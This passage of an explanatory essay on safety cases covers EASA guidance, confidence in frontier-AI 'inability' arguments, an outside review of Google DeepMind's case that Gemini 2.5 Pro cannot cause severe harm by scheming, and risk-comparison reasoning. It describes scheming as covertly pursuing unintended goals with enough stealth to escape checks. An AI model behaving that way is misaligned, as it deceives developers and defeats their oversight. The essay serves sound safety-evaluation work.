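The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), asks for evidence that a learned system works safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions, including robustness tests and monitoring in use. It suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

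Much of the detail is still in draft. In June 2026, EASA proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, and took comments until August.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also adopted the idea. In many of their safety cases, they make an "inability" argument, which is that a model isn't capable enough to cause a certain harm. The evidence is often that the model failed a set of tests, so the case depends on whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed.

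Barrett and colleagues examined how confident anyone can be in such an argument. They took a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which every part had to hold. If the parts are independent and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To reach 95% overall, each part needs about a 99.3% chance of being right. They doubt that developers can reach that level for judgements about the future, and a complete case has many more than seven parts.

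Several separate arguments for the same claim might strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. But two arguments that rely on the same flawed test could easily fail together.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate these probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate. They found the process of estimating confidence more useful than the numbers, because it exposed gaps in the argument. Standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much assurance is enough for a given risk, but frontier AI has no equivalent.

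*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes outside criticism of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that it lacked at least one of them.

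Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They praised its clear structure but found that it didn't define severe harm or describe the system. The case didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by a company with about 185,000 employees.

They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

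The CrowdStrike example is a serious defeater, because it shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a deliberate saboteur would escape notice.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more broadly, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that frontier AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" but neglected much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers first identify hazards, then try to remove or reduce them throughout design and use, and document the risks that remain. Frontier AI cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions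 made throughout their design, not simply because they don't crash in tests.

The missing descriptions in the DeepMind case support this criticism. But the comparison with aircraft has limits, because engineers can usually explain why a stronger bolt makes a wing safer, while nobody can yet trace most of a large network's behaviour to particular design decisions. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing. Feakins and colleagues accept that many older quantitative methods may not work well for such models.

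They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the beginning of development. A safety case would be less likely to become a formality if reviewers were free to publish the defeaters they find.

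### Should a rare failure block use?

One view is that if a policy has a known catastrophic failure, nobody should use it where lives are at stake, however rarely the failure has occurred. The opposing view is that the policy only has to be safer than whatever it replaces. Human drivers also make fatal mistakes, and banning a system that makes fewer of them would lead to more deaths.

Hawkins and colleagues allow a comparison with an existing system as one way to set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose people currently drive the delivery vehicles and collide in 12% of missions. The policy collides in 5.4%, and a harmful sensor error would make every affected mission end in a collision. If such errors occur in a share q of missions, independently of the other collisions, the policy is better as long as

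0.054 + 0.946q < 0.12,

which means q must be below about 7%. On this view, the attack matters only if it makes q that high.

The argument for blocking use is strongest when nobody can put a limit on q, for example when an attacker can choose when to attack. The same false readings could also make every vehicle running the policy crash at once. Averages obscure this danger, so the comparison should include the worst hour as well as the average mission.

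A rule against any possible catastrophe, though, would forbid almost everything if taken to its limit. Feakins and colleagues note that if the harm is as bad as human extinction, even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. They point to a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. A developer can use this principle to decide when to stop spending on safety, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

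The UN rules for road vehicles use a competent and careful driver as the comparison, which is a stricter standard than an average driver. Some uses of frontier AI have no existing system to compare with. If a model does work that nobody did before, its developer has to justify the whole risk by the benefits of that work.
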